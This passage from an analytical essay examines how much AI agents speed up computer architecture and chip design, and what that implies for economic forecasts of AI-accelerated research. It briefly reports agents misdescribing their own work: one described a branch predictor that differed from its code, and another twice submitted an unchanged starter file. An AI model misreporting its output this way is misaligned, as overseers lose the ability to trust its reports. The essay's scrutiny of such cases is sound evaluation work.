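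The agent's notes suggest it reasoned about hardware. In one run it concluded that the caches were larger than necessary and shrank them to make room for more cores. One of the multiplications then ran 9% slower, so the agent dropped the idea. When the parameters were anonymous, its notes were only about coordinates and scores.

Some of the 12.3% may come from information the agent with named parameters had about this particular simulator, rather than from its general knowledge. In the same run, the agent read the simulator's source code, found that the memory bandwidth was fixed, and so rejected its critic's advice to raise the bandwidth. Its prompt also gave the default value of every parameter. The anonymous version's prompt gave no defaults, and its interface hid the hardware model.

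With anonymous parameters, the critic improved the agent's average by 4.7% and cut its simulator calls by 22%. With named parameters, it made the average about 3.5% worse and more than doubled the number of calls. Sharan and colleagues conclude that knowledge and criticism are partial substitutes, since both suggest where the agent should look next. The critic closes 77% of the gap between the two versions for the best designs, but only 39% on average, so their statement that it closes most of the gap is true only of the best designs.

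There were only five or six runs of each kind, and many quite different designs were almost equally fast. Sharan and colleagues suspect that the problem was too easy to show the full value of understanding hardware. The agent chose among preset parameters, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could invent a new mechanism.

### Inventing a mechanism

Gauntlet tests invention more directly. Sankaralingam took 95 papers from two leading conferences, ISCA 2025 and HPCA 2026, that propose new mechanisms. For each paper, the pipeline worked as follows:

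1. A language model read the first three pages and described the problem, including its symptoms and the reason why simple fixes fail. People checked that the description didn't give away the solution.
2. Another model, which saw only this description, proposed five mechanisms.
3. A third model compared each proposal with the full paper and judged how similar and how good it was.

This produced 475 proposals. According to the judge, 232 of them (49%) rediscovered the paper's own mechanism and 239 (50%) were good alternatives.

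The paper's figures are inconsistent. Sankaralingam reports a 95% success rate, but the two groups total 471 of 475, or 99%. Another passage lists 165 attempts, with 32% rediscoveries and 64% alternatives. The paper also sometimes gives the number of papers as 85. The smaller figures may come from an earlier experiment.

Nearly half is still a high rate of rediscovery, and memory probably doesn't explain most of it. Sankaralingam used Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data ends in May 2025, so it could have seen preprints of some of the papers but not the published versions. A bigger concern is that a description can point towards a solution without naming it. The original researchers had already worked out which symptom mattered and why the obvious fixes wouldn't work, and the model received both.

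Each proposal took 10 to 20 minutes. Sankaralingam compares this with the weeks or months that an architect would need and calls it an acceleration of "four to five orders of magnitude", or 10,000 to 100,000 times. But a 160-hour working month is only 640 times as long as 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per proposal, a speedup of 10,000 would require the architect to spend almost 16 working months on one idea, and a speedup of 100,000 would require 13 years. If nights and weekends count, three calendar months is about 13,000 times as long as 10 minutes.

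The comparison also leaves out most of what an architect does in those months, including building and simulating the mechanism. Gauntlet's proposals are descriptions with test plans, and Sankaralingam gives no simulated speedup for any of the 471. If inventing a mechanism takes one month of a year-long project, making that step 640 times faster makes the whole project only 1.09 times faster.

### Letting a language model judge

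Gauntlet's success rate depends on a lenient judge. Under the judge's instructions, a proposal counts as a rediscovery if it uses the same insight as the paper, even with a different implementation, although Sankaralingam describes all 232 rediscoveries as exact matches. A successful proposal also had to be worthy of publication at ISCA. ISCA rejects most submissions, so a judge that accepts 99% of proposals probably doesn't separate strong ideas from mediocre ones.

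Wang and colleagues also used a language model to look for new mechanisms, but found only one in 72 designs. It was a replacement policy by GPT-5.5 that chose blocks to evict almost at random and performed 9% worse than LRU.

The difference arises partly because Gauntlet's prompt required a novel mechanism and prohibited incremental tuning, while ArchEval's agents had to write working code that scored well. The two judges also defined novelty differently, so a count of new ideas means little without the judge's definition. ArchEval's judge didn't count a combination of up to three known techniques as new, so Policy31 might well have failed that test.

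An agent's description of its design can also be wrong. In one ArchEval run, Gemma described a branch predictor with a single table of past outcomes, but its code contained two predictors and a third table to choose between them. Gemini 3.5 Flash twice submitted the starter file unchanged. A judge that reads the code can catch both problems, but Gauntlet's judge had only descriptions of the proposed mechanisms.

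### Whether problems or evaluations are scarce

Sankaralingam, who predicts that purely human architecture research will be obsolete within two years, argues that good solutions are now plentiful and that the bottleneck is stating the right problem. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' experience with ArchAgent was that slow simulation limits the search, and they expect checking finished designs to remain a bottleneck.

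Sankaralingam and Gupta's group partly mean different things by evaluation. Sankaralingam writes that evaluation is no longer the bottleneck, mainly because agents can quickly write the code for an experiment. Gupta and colleagues are concerned with running the experiment, and an agent that writes a policy in 15 minutes may still wait 12 hours for the result. Sankaralingam's position also shifts. In a post on Computer Architecture Today, Sankaralingam describes the field as "bottlenecked by evaluation and telemetry" (telemetry is performance data from chips in use), then later calls identifying the right problem the scarce intellectual act.

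To get around slow simulation, Sankaralingam proposes an "idea factory" that would narrow down 10,000 candidates every week:

| Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Language models look for basic errors | 10,000 |
| Several agents review the survivors from different points of view | 2,000 |
| Designs that pass the review | 500 |
| Agents estimate performance with formulas | 100 |
| Agents write a small simulator for each design | 20 |
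| Agents add the design to ChampSim or gem5 | 5 |
| Engineers develop the design further | 1–2 |

Nobody has reported running such a factory at this scale. Gauntlet generated about 250 ideas a day, or 1,750 a week.

Only 20 of the 10,000 candidates would reach a simulator, whereas ArchAgent tries to simulate every policy that compiles. Giving all 10,000 the same 38 one-hour simulations as Policy31's candidates would occupy about 2,260 processor cores for the whole week. The factory avoids most of these simulations by relying on predictions, which were the agents' weakest point in ArchEval.

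For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose the quality of the 10,000 designs follows a normal distribution, agents pick the 20 they expect to be best, and simulation then identifies the best of those 20.

| Pairs of designs that agents rank correctly | Quality of the chosen design, in standard deviations above average | Chance that the best of the 10,000 is among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
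| 50% (guessing) | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 60% (GPT-5.5's median in ArchEval) | 2.8 | 4% |
| 80% (ArchEval's pass mark) | 3.7 | 65% |
| No prediction; all 10,000 go to the simulator | 3.9 | 100% |

Even weak predictions are useful. If they were right for 60% of pairs, the factory would almost certainly miss the best design but would find a fairly good one with 0.2% of the simulations. At 80%, it would do nearly as well as simulating everything. Better predictions would relieve much of the bottleneck that Gupta and colleagues describe, at least for research that compares very different designs. They would help less with policies that differ by only 1%.

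Good evidence also supports Sankaralingam's view that the choice of problem matters. ArchAgent's gain over the best human policy per day of search was about 50 times larger on Google's traces than on SPEC, and it was people who decided to try Google's traces.

Sankaralingam's main example is a problem that the whole industry overlooked. A language model processes the user's prompt and then generates the answer. Computing power limits the first phase, and memory limits the second. Using different chips for the two phases could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput, but chip companies kept selling one design for both, and researchers did not formally describe the opportunity until 2024.

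No one knows whether agents would have noticed it sooner. After solving a problem, Gauntlet does generate new ones, by trying to identify which bottleneck will appear next, which other fields have the same problem, and whether the problem needs solving at all. Sankaralingam doesn't report how good the resulting problems are. If language models can produce problems as easily as solutions, the difficult part will be choosing which problems to solve. To choose, an architect needs data on real workloads, most of which belongs to large cloud companies, and has to estimate a solution's benefit before anyone has built it.

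## From a simulated design to a finished chip

Policy31 exists only as C++ code for a simulator. Before anyone could buy a processor that uses it, engineers would have to turn the code into circuits, check them, fit them onto a chip and have a factory make it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. The agent's 18-day search would be a small part of that time.

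### The steps after simulation

| Step | What happens | For a new cache policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | engineers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code | Policy31's use counts become two bits of storage per block, plus logic to update them |
| Verification | engineers run tests on the RTL and compare the results with a reference | they check, for instance, that the cache never loses a write |
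| Layout | software turns the RTL into logic gates, places them and routes the wires | the logic that picks a block to evict has to meet its deadline |
| Manufacture | a factory makes patterned masks from the final layout, then the chips | the logic can no longer change, though adjustable settings can |
| Testing | engineers run the first chips | they can finally measure the gain on real programs |
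| Software | programmers adapt compilers, drivers and operating systems | a policy with adjustable settings needs software to load them |

Sending the final layout to the factory is called tape-out. The steps before it overlap, and engineers who find a problem late have to return to an earlier one. For example, if they find during layout that the eviction logic is too slow, they have to change the RTL and repeat much of the verification.

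A bug in a processor that Krishna and colleagues' agent designed shows what verification involves. When a test program jumped from address 0x2008 to 0x2020, the processor should have discarded the instruction it had already fetched from 0x200c, but executed it instead. As a result, the program's third register write put 0x300c in register 5. In Spike, a reference simulator for the same instruction set, the third write put 0x3224 in register 2. The agent found the mismatch and traced it to the logic that discards instructions. A trace-driven simulator such as ChampSim can't reveal a bug like this.

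Engineers test so heavily because they can't patch a circuit after manufacture. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, put the cost of one set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip at over $30 million. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. (Siemens sells verification tools.)

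### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If one part of a process takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose exploring designs takes 20% of a project's time and an agent makes that step 5 times faster, the top of the range for Policy31. Exploration then takes 4% of the original time, and everything else still takes 80%. The whole project takes 84% of the original time, so it is 1.19 times faster. Even instant exploration would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

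The 20% is an assumption, but the share for verification comes from the survey. This table applies both to a 24-month project and leaves 30% for the other steps:

| What becomes faster | Project length, months | Speedup of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration, 5 times | 20.2 | 1.19 |
| Verification, 1.5 times | 20.0 | 1.20 |
| Exploration 5 times, verification 1.5 times | 16.2 | 1.49 |
| Exploration and verification, 5 times | 10.6 | 2.27 |
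| Everything except verification, 5 times | 14.4 | 1.67 |

A modest improvement in verification saves as much time as a fivefold improvement in exploration. NVIDIA claims a similarly modest improvement for part of verification. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026), the company said that two widely used verification tools run 1.5 times faster on its own Vera processors. Verification as a whole would speed up by less, because engineers also spend time writing tests and working out why they failed.

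The law also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If two teams work in parallel and one finishes in a day instead of a month, the project ends sooner only if someone was waiting for that team. So a step's share of the labour may not predict how much calendar time an agent would save.

### AlphaChip and its human baseline

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to speed up layout, and the most disputed. It decides where to put macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memory arrays. It uses reinforcement learning rather than a language model. It places macros one at a time on a grid and learns from a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. It is trained on blocks from earlier chips before it starts on a new one.

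Google DeepMind says in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* that AlphaChip produces layouts in hours instead of "weeks or months of human effort". Its 2021 paper in *Nature* reported a time of under six hours. In the original preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the human baseline was a production team that had refined its layout over several weeks, using feedback from a commercial design tool. If "several" means three, AlphaChip was at least 84 times faster in calendar time.

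Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found nothing like that advantage. They compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence, and simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. These are the results for a four-core processor called BlackParrot, using a 45-nanometre design kit:

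| Method | Time, hours | Computing, CPU-hours | Wire length, AlphaChip = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 64 | 21,507 | 1.00 |
| Simulated annealing | 11.2 | 896 | 0.87 |
| Human experts | under 12 | – | 0.78 |
| Cadence's tool | 0.33 | 2.6 | 0.70 |

(Shorter wires are better. The CPU-hours count each graphics processor as ten CPUs.)

Google researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an earlier version of this comparison skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too soon and tested designs unlike modern chips. Most of these objections were fair, and Cheng and colleagues addressed much of them in the updated study. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, raised the number of data-collection jobs from 26 to 256, doubled the suggested training and added 7-nanometre designs.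 Humans still did better than AlphaChip in five of six tests on the larger designs, but AlphaChip beat annealing on one measure of timing in six of nine tests.

The 64 hours is longer than AlphaChip usually takes. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their machines trained it about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's recommended set-up. Adjusting for the slower machines and the doubled training would cut the time to about 12 hours, roughly what the human experts needed.

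So the speedup is 84 or more against a production team, about 1 against experts working on a public test design, and far below 1 against the commercial tool. The production team presumably had to meet stricter requirements, which would explain some of the extra weeks it took. But a company choosing a method today would compare AlphaChip with the best available tool, and Google hasn't published that comparison for its own chips. Communications of the ACM reported in 2024 that many experts had been asking for such proof for over three years.

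Google keeps using the method. Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, reports that AlphaChip contributed layouts to the last three generations of the company's AI chips, called TPUs. This is decent evidence that it helps Google's engineers, who can train it on designs outsiders don't have, but weak evidence for any particular time saving.

### NVIDIA's standard cells

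A chip's logic consists of many copies of small circuits called standard cells, and each new manufacturing process requires new layouts for them. PC Gamer quotes Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, as saying in 2026 that designing the layouts for 2,500 to 3,000 cells used to take eight people about 10 months. A reinforcement-learning program called NVCell now does this work overnight on one graphics processor. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, Dally says that the results are better than human designs.

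Ten months is about 300 nights, so the calendar speedup for this task is about 300 times. These figures are NVIDIA's own, and a full comparison would also count the work of building NVCell and checking its cells. Still, the human baseline is unusually clear, because Dally gives both the number of people and the time they took.

The effect on a whole chip is much smaller. A project with 300 engineers uses 7,200 person-months over two years. Removing all 80 person-months of cell layout would save 1.1% of the labour. It could save more calendar time if other teams were waiting for the cells. Tom's Hardware reports that Dally doesn't think AI is close to designing a whole processor by itself.

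### Google's TPU circuit and OpenAI's first chip

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent, also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of TPU chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called the circuit counterintuitive yet efficient, but only Google has described it. The circuit shows that an agent's design can pass a company's checks for manufacture. The speedup is unknown because Google doesn't report how long the same change would have taken human engineers.

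OpenAI (2026) states that its first chip, Jalapeño, which runs language models, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. That would be 2 to 4 times faster than the usual 18 to 36 months. But OpenAI attributes the speed to close work between its software and hardware teams, the experience of its partner Broadcom, and its own models, which accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". The announcement doesn't separate their contributions. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom supplied expertise in connectivity and other areas.

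In Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes giving AI models components that people had already optimised and getting "massive area reductions". Engineers would usually have found the same improvements weeks or months later. But if they would have stopped optimising before then, the models made the chip smaller without shortening the project.

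### A processor from a 219-word specification

Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor tried to automate all the steps up to tape-out. They gave their agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor and access to Spike. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the RTL and a test for each module, and compared the whole processor with Spike. It then used the timing reports from the layout software to revise the RTL. It took several versions of the processor to a finished layout in 12 hours.

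The best version reached 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. It has no caches of its own and starts at most one instruction per cycle. Nobody has manufactured it, and its layout uses an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but isn't tied to any factory. Krishna and colleagues report no human team's time for the same specification, so the speedup can't be calculated.

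An expert had to write the specification, because without a limit on average cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also sometimes reasoned about RTL as if it were ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make the circuit faster.

In May, a version with newer models handled a harder job. It spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory of language models, and laid it out for an FPGA. Verification and meeting the clock target used the most tokens, much as they take the most effort in human teams. Krishna and colleagues tested the full system with a context of only 64 tokens because they had too few simulation servers. They mention 32,000 tokens as a size they could test with more machines.

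Other agents have tested their processors on real hardware. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) records 115 RTL simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 runs on a physical board. A person set the goals, suggested directions such as out-of-order execution, and approved the work.

Shao's *The New Golden Edge for the Computer Architect* describes a more ordinary project at Berkeley, in which fewer than ten student researchers took a graphics processor from concept to the verge of tape-out in six months. Most of them had never taped out a chip before. AI helped with scripts, unit tests and tedious parts of the RTL, while the students did the architectural reasoning "in the old-fashioned way". Shao doesn't say how long a similar team would have taken without AI.

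### Steps that are hard to speed up

Making an advanced chip takes a factory several months, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence. Designing the chip faster doesn't shorten any of these steps. The finished chips need testing before customers can use them. OpenAI had working samples of Jalapeño in June 2026 and planned its first deployment by the end of the year, up to six months later.

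Most projects go through manufacture more than once. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a blog post on the same survey, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. That is about 16 people if all 320 answered, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the large majority reported more than one round.

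These rounds greatly reduce the benefit of faster design. Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, a speedup of 6. If each chip then needs two four-month rounds of manufacture, the total falls from 26–44 months to 11–14, a speedup of only 2.4 to 3.1. Better verification could shorten the total both by taking less time itself and by avoiding a second round.

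AI hasn't obviously had that effect yet. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents use some form of AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The 2026 survey was the first to report on AI use, so it can't show how first-version success changed as that use grew. Siemens doesn't say what caused the fall since 2024, which may be due to more complicated chips.

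Some failures appear only when the parts work together. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes products that fail even though each block is correct and the software starts properly in emulation. The fault may lie in how the software, power management and workload interact, and there may be no specification for that interaction. An agent that speeds up checking each block against its own specification won't find a fault in behavior that no specification covers.

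People also have to decide whether to manufacture a design. Krishna and colleagues call human review "the major bottleneck" for their newer system, and the only remedy they offer is for designers to think through the main constraints beforehand. In *Architecture 2.0*, Reddi (2026) expects this problem to become general as designs become easy to generate and companies have to choose which ones to commit to. A wrong choice can mean paying for another set of masks.

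### Chips that nobody would otherwise make

All these ratios assume that agents and people design the same chip. Cheaper design could also lead companies to make chips they would otherwise never have started, which a time ratio doesn't count. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to make chips profitable in markets that are now too small.

As a rough example, suppose a chip costs $400 million to develop, including $30 million for one set of masks, and each unit sold earns $100 above its manufacturing cost. The company has to sell 4 million chips to break even. If agents cut every development cost except the masks to a fifth, it has to sell about 1 million. Even if those other costs fell to zero, it would still have to sell 300,000 to cover the masks, which cost the same whoever designs the chip. Masks are much cheaper for older manufacturing processes, so small markets would probably benefit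 first from chips made with those processes.

Faster design also lets a chip match newer software. Sankaralingam argues that architects must guess years ahead what programs will need, and often guess wrong. With a shorter design cycle, they could work from measurements of current programs. Google announced the compression method TurboQuant on 24 March 2026, and Krishna and colleagues published their accelerator for it 44 days later. A manufactured chip would still have arrived many months later, and a better method might exist by then.

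Researchers can avoid the wait for a factory either by leaving settings adjustable in the finished chip, as Policy31-Tuned would, or by using an FPGA, which lowers performance. Design Conductor's encryption circuit ran at 1 GHz on an FPGA and 3.2 GHz in a simulated 7-nanometre layout.

More kinds of chip also require more software. Shao expects specialised designs to become worthwhile for the largest uses of AI, but points out that they often have their own instruction sets and can't run existing programs. AI may make it easier to write the software for each chip. Getting many different chips to work together on one task is harder, and Shao doesn't expect AI to solve that as easily.

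## What the measurements imply for forecasts of faster research

The ratios so far compare one project, or one step of a project, with and without an agent. People who forecast AI-accelerated research need the same ratio for a whole field:

field-level acceleration = the field's rate of progress with AI ÷ its rate without AI

Once most researchers use AI, nobody can observe the rate of progress without it, so forecasters have to estimate that rate from earlier years. This is fairly easy for cache replacement. In Shah and colleagues' tests without prefetching, the gain over LRU rose from 3.4% for SHiP (2011) to 5.7% for Mockingjay (2022), or about 0.2 percentage points a year. Policy31 came out four years after Mockingjay and beat it by 0.8 points without prefetching, also about 0.2 points a year. The two studies used different set-ups, and one policy is a very small sample. But by this measure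 the field-level acceleration is about 1, although the agent was an estimated 3 to 5 times faster at the design work.

Both figures can be right, because design work takes up little of the time between one design and the next. The 72 to 120 days of design work implied for Mockingjay are 3% to 5% of the six years between Hawkeye and Mockingjay. If an agent had cut 120 days to 18, Mockingjay would have appeared about three months earlier, and the field would have moved 5% faster.

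An agent could also raise the pace by much more than 5 times, because it can work on caches when no architect would. Gains level off, so a search won't sustain Policy31's rate of 0.05 points a day for a full year, which would add 18 points, 90 times the historical pace. In Shah and colleagues' tests, even Belady's rule beat Mockingjay by only 0.3 points. The field-level figure therefore depends at least as much on how often people run the agent and how much improvement is left to find as on the agent's speed.

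### Converting a component's speedup

Suppose a typical project takes a year, including four months of search, and gains 1.2 points. Now suppose an agent does the search instead and, like Policy31, gains 0.9 points in 18 days.

| What the ratio covers | Assumption | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The search | 0.05 points a day instead of 0.01 | 5 |
| The whole project | the other eight months stay the same | 1.40 |
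| The gain per project | 0.9 points instead of 1.2 | 1.05 |
| The whole field | 40% of progress comes from projects like this | 1.02 |

The second row follows Amdahl's law. In the third row, a team still needs the same eight months of other work for a smaller gain, so a fast search that finds less can leave it barely better off. In the last row, the overall speedup is an average of the components' speedups instead of following Amdahl's law, because different components advance in parallel.

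These assumptions are rough, and an agent that also built the experiments would do much better. But gains in different components, such as prefetchers and replacement policies, overlap, which reduces the total further.

### Ideas get harder to find

Each gain in a mature field tends to take more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this by splitting progress into two factors:

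rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

For nearly half a century the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found a fall of about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year for the average firm. (The chip figures describe the people who shrink transistors more than the people who design caches.)

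A model by the economist Charles Jones, a co-author of that study, explains the fall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also start from it. In its simplest form:

rate of progress = constant × research effort ÷ (level reached)^β

The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. For chip density it is about 6.8/35, or 0.19. Now suppose AI makes every chip researcher four times as productive overnight, and the number of researchers keeps growing at 6.8% a year:

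| Years after the change | Field-level acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.2 |

The acceleration fades because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The field still ends up permanently about 20 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A forecast of "four times faster" therefore needs a date, and the speedup lasts only if AI keeps improving.

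Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's work. Economists model this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort produces 3.2 times the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this term, and Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the limit on parallel work its main objection to forecasts of runaway progress. In architecture, ten agents that all start from Mockingjay may well each add a usage counter. The limit on rounds makes this worse, and extra machines don't raise that limit.

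### More researchers, the same simulators

Extra researchers also need something to test their ideas on. In AI research that is computing power for experiments, and in architecture it is simulator time. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how well labour can replace computing power. They used a standard formula from economics:

effective research = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

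*K* is computing power, *L* is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other is.

Suppose agents raise a laboratory's labour from 1 to 10 while its simulation cluster stays at 1, and the weights are equal. With weak substitution (σ = 0.5), ρ is −1:

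effective research = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.82

With strong substitution (σ = 2), ρ is 0.5:

effective research = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.33

The table adds other values of σ and a hundredfold increase in labour.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

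More time to think can substitute for simulation to the extent that it lets architects work out which designs are worth simulating, without running each one for hours. The ArchEval results suggest that this substitution is weak for now, because the best agent ranked only about 60% of pairs of its own designs correctly without simulating them.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and they measured how far the companies shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which indicates strong substitution.

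They then changed only the measure of computing power, from the raw amount to the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a company could run. The estimate dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero means no substitution. The two results differ because a unit of computing power got cheaper, while leading models grew so fast that a full-size experiment got more expensive.

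Architects face the same choice of unit, since they can measure computing capacity in core-hours or in completed evaluations. Doubling a cluster's cores doubles its core-hours, but the cluster may complete fewer evaluations than before if researchers move from one-core tests to four-core tests that take days. Shorter traces allow more evaluations, much as small experiments do in AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the estimates inconclusive, partly because of the data. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI in 2024 used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. The size of the ratio wouldn't affect σ if the ratio never changed, but when two figures for it differ by a factor of 27, there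 is little reason to think anyone knows whether it changed.

Spending provides a rough check for architecture. If a team spends efficiently, an input's share of the total cost equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. In BOOMerang, language models cost about $110 per translated feature and computing about $181, so 1% more agent labour would raise output by 0.38% and 1% more computing by 0.62%. If those shares stayed fixed (σ = 1), ten times the agent labour would give 2.4 times the output. The estimate leaves out staff costs, and university researchers don't necessarily choose the cheapest mix of inputs. Still, it suggests that simulation and testing already matter more than agent labour in at least one large project.

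### When progress feeds on itself

So far AI has made research faster by a fixed amount. Many forecasts depend on a loop in which AI improves AI, and the better AI then does more research. Whitfill and Wu's conditions for runaway growth under fixed computing power are simple when written with β and λ:

| Substitution between labour and computing power | Progress runs away if |
|---|---|
| Strong (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
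| Intermediate (σ = 1) | (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β |
| Weak (σ below 1) | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because progress would then keep accelerating even with a constant number of human researchers. The forecast therefore depends heavily on σ.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ by measuring the strength of the loop directly:

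loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates without more people or computers if the product of the three terms is above 1. The first term is estimated at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been roughly tripling each year. The third is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to accelerate, the second would therefore have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

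Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point when compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect of each point to keep growing. Stronger models have come out since their September calculation.

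A loop below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9% a point (0.087 in the formula's logarithmic units), the loop strength is about 0.57. An outside improvement of 1% then leads to another 0.57%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on until the total is about 2.3%. If the strength stayed constant, progress would eventually settle at about 2.3 times its pace without the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system and then progress stalls. This may happen because other parts become the bottleneck or because the improved part has limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's computing power, for instance, better code can at most double its speed. Cache replacement on SPEC also seems to have little room for improvement, at least without prefetching.

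Bottlenecks may not last, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks only humans can do limit the overall pace. But better AI also reduces the number of those tasks, and if that number falls fast enough, progress can keep accelerating. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that corresponds to simulation in architecture.

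### From AI to chips and back

AI can speed up its own development by improving its software, by designing better chips, or by helping people build more chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* focuses on software and estimates that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. In its model, this accelerates progress and could lead to dramatically better systems within months on the same computers.

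The chip loop, in which a better model helps engineers design a chip, a factory makes it, and a company installs it and trains the next model on it, takes longer. Designing and making the chip, with two rounds of manufacture, takes about 26 to 44 months now and would take perhaps 11 to 14 months if agents sped up the design as much as Verkor's team predicts. New factories take years to build.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields in which progress in one helps the others. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In that time, the chip loop, from a better model to the chip that trains its successor, could run about twice at today's pace and about six times at the faster pace. Chip companies can release a product every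 year by overlapping generations, but that doesn't shorten the loop.

The chip feedback loop looks very strong on paper. The usual test, as Epoch AI describes it for software, is whether quality has grown faster than research effort. In Bloom and colleagues' data, chip density grew by 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 6.8%, so each 1% of extra research effort eventually produced about 5% more density. Researchers usually cite these data as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but the data also suggest that chip research responds very well to extra effort.

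The results from architecture agents are much smaller. Policy62 made simulated data-centre processors about 5% faster than SHiP did. If a finished processor ran ChampSim 5% faster, Policy31's 18-day search would take 17.1 days, but architects would have waited years for the chip. ChampSim may also benefit less than the Google programs that Policy62 was designed for. AI training mostly runs on other kinds of chip. For those, the closest evidence is the circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's TPUs, and Google hasn't said how much it contributes. AlphaEvolve's software improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu.

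Buying more chips currently has a far larger effect than improving their design. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity grows about 32 times in the 35 months it takes to design and manufacture an average new chip. A design that is 5% better barely changes that total, while one that doubled performance would let capacity reach it seven months sooner.

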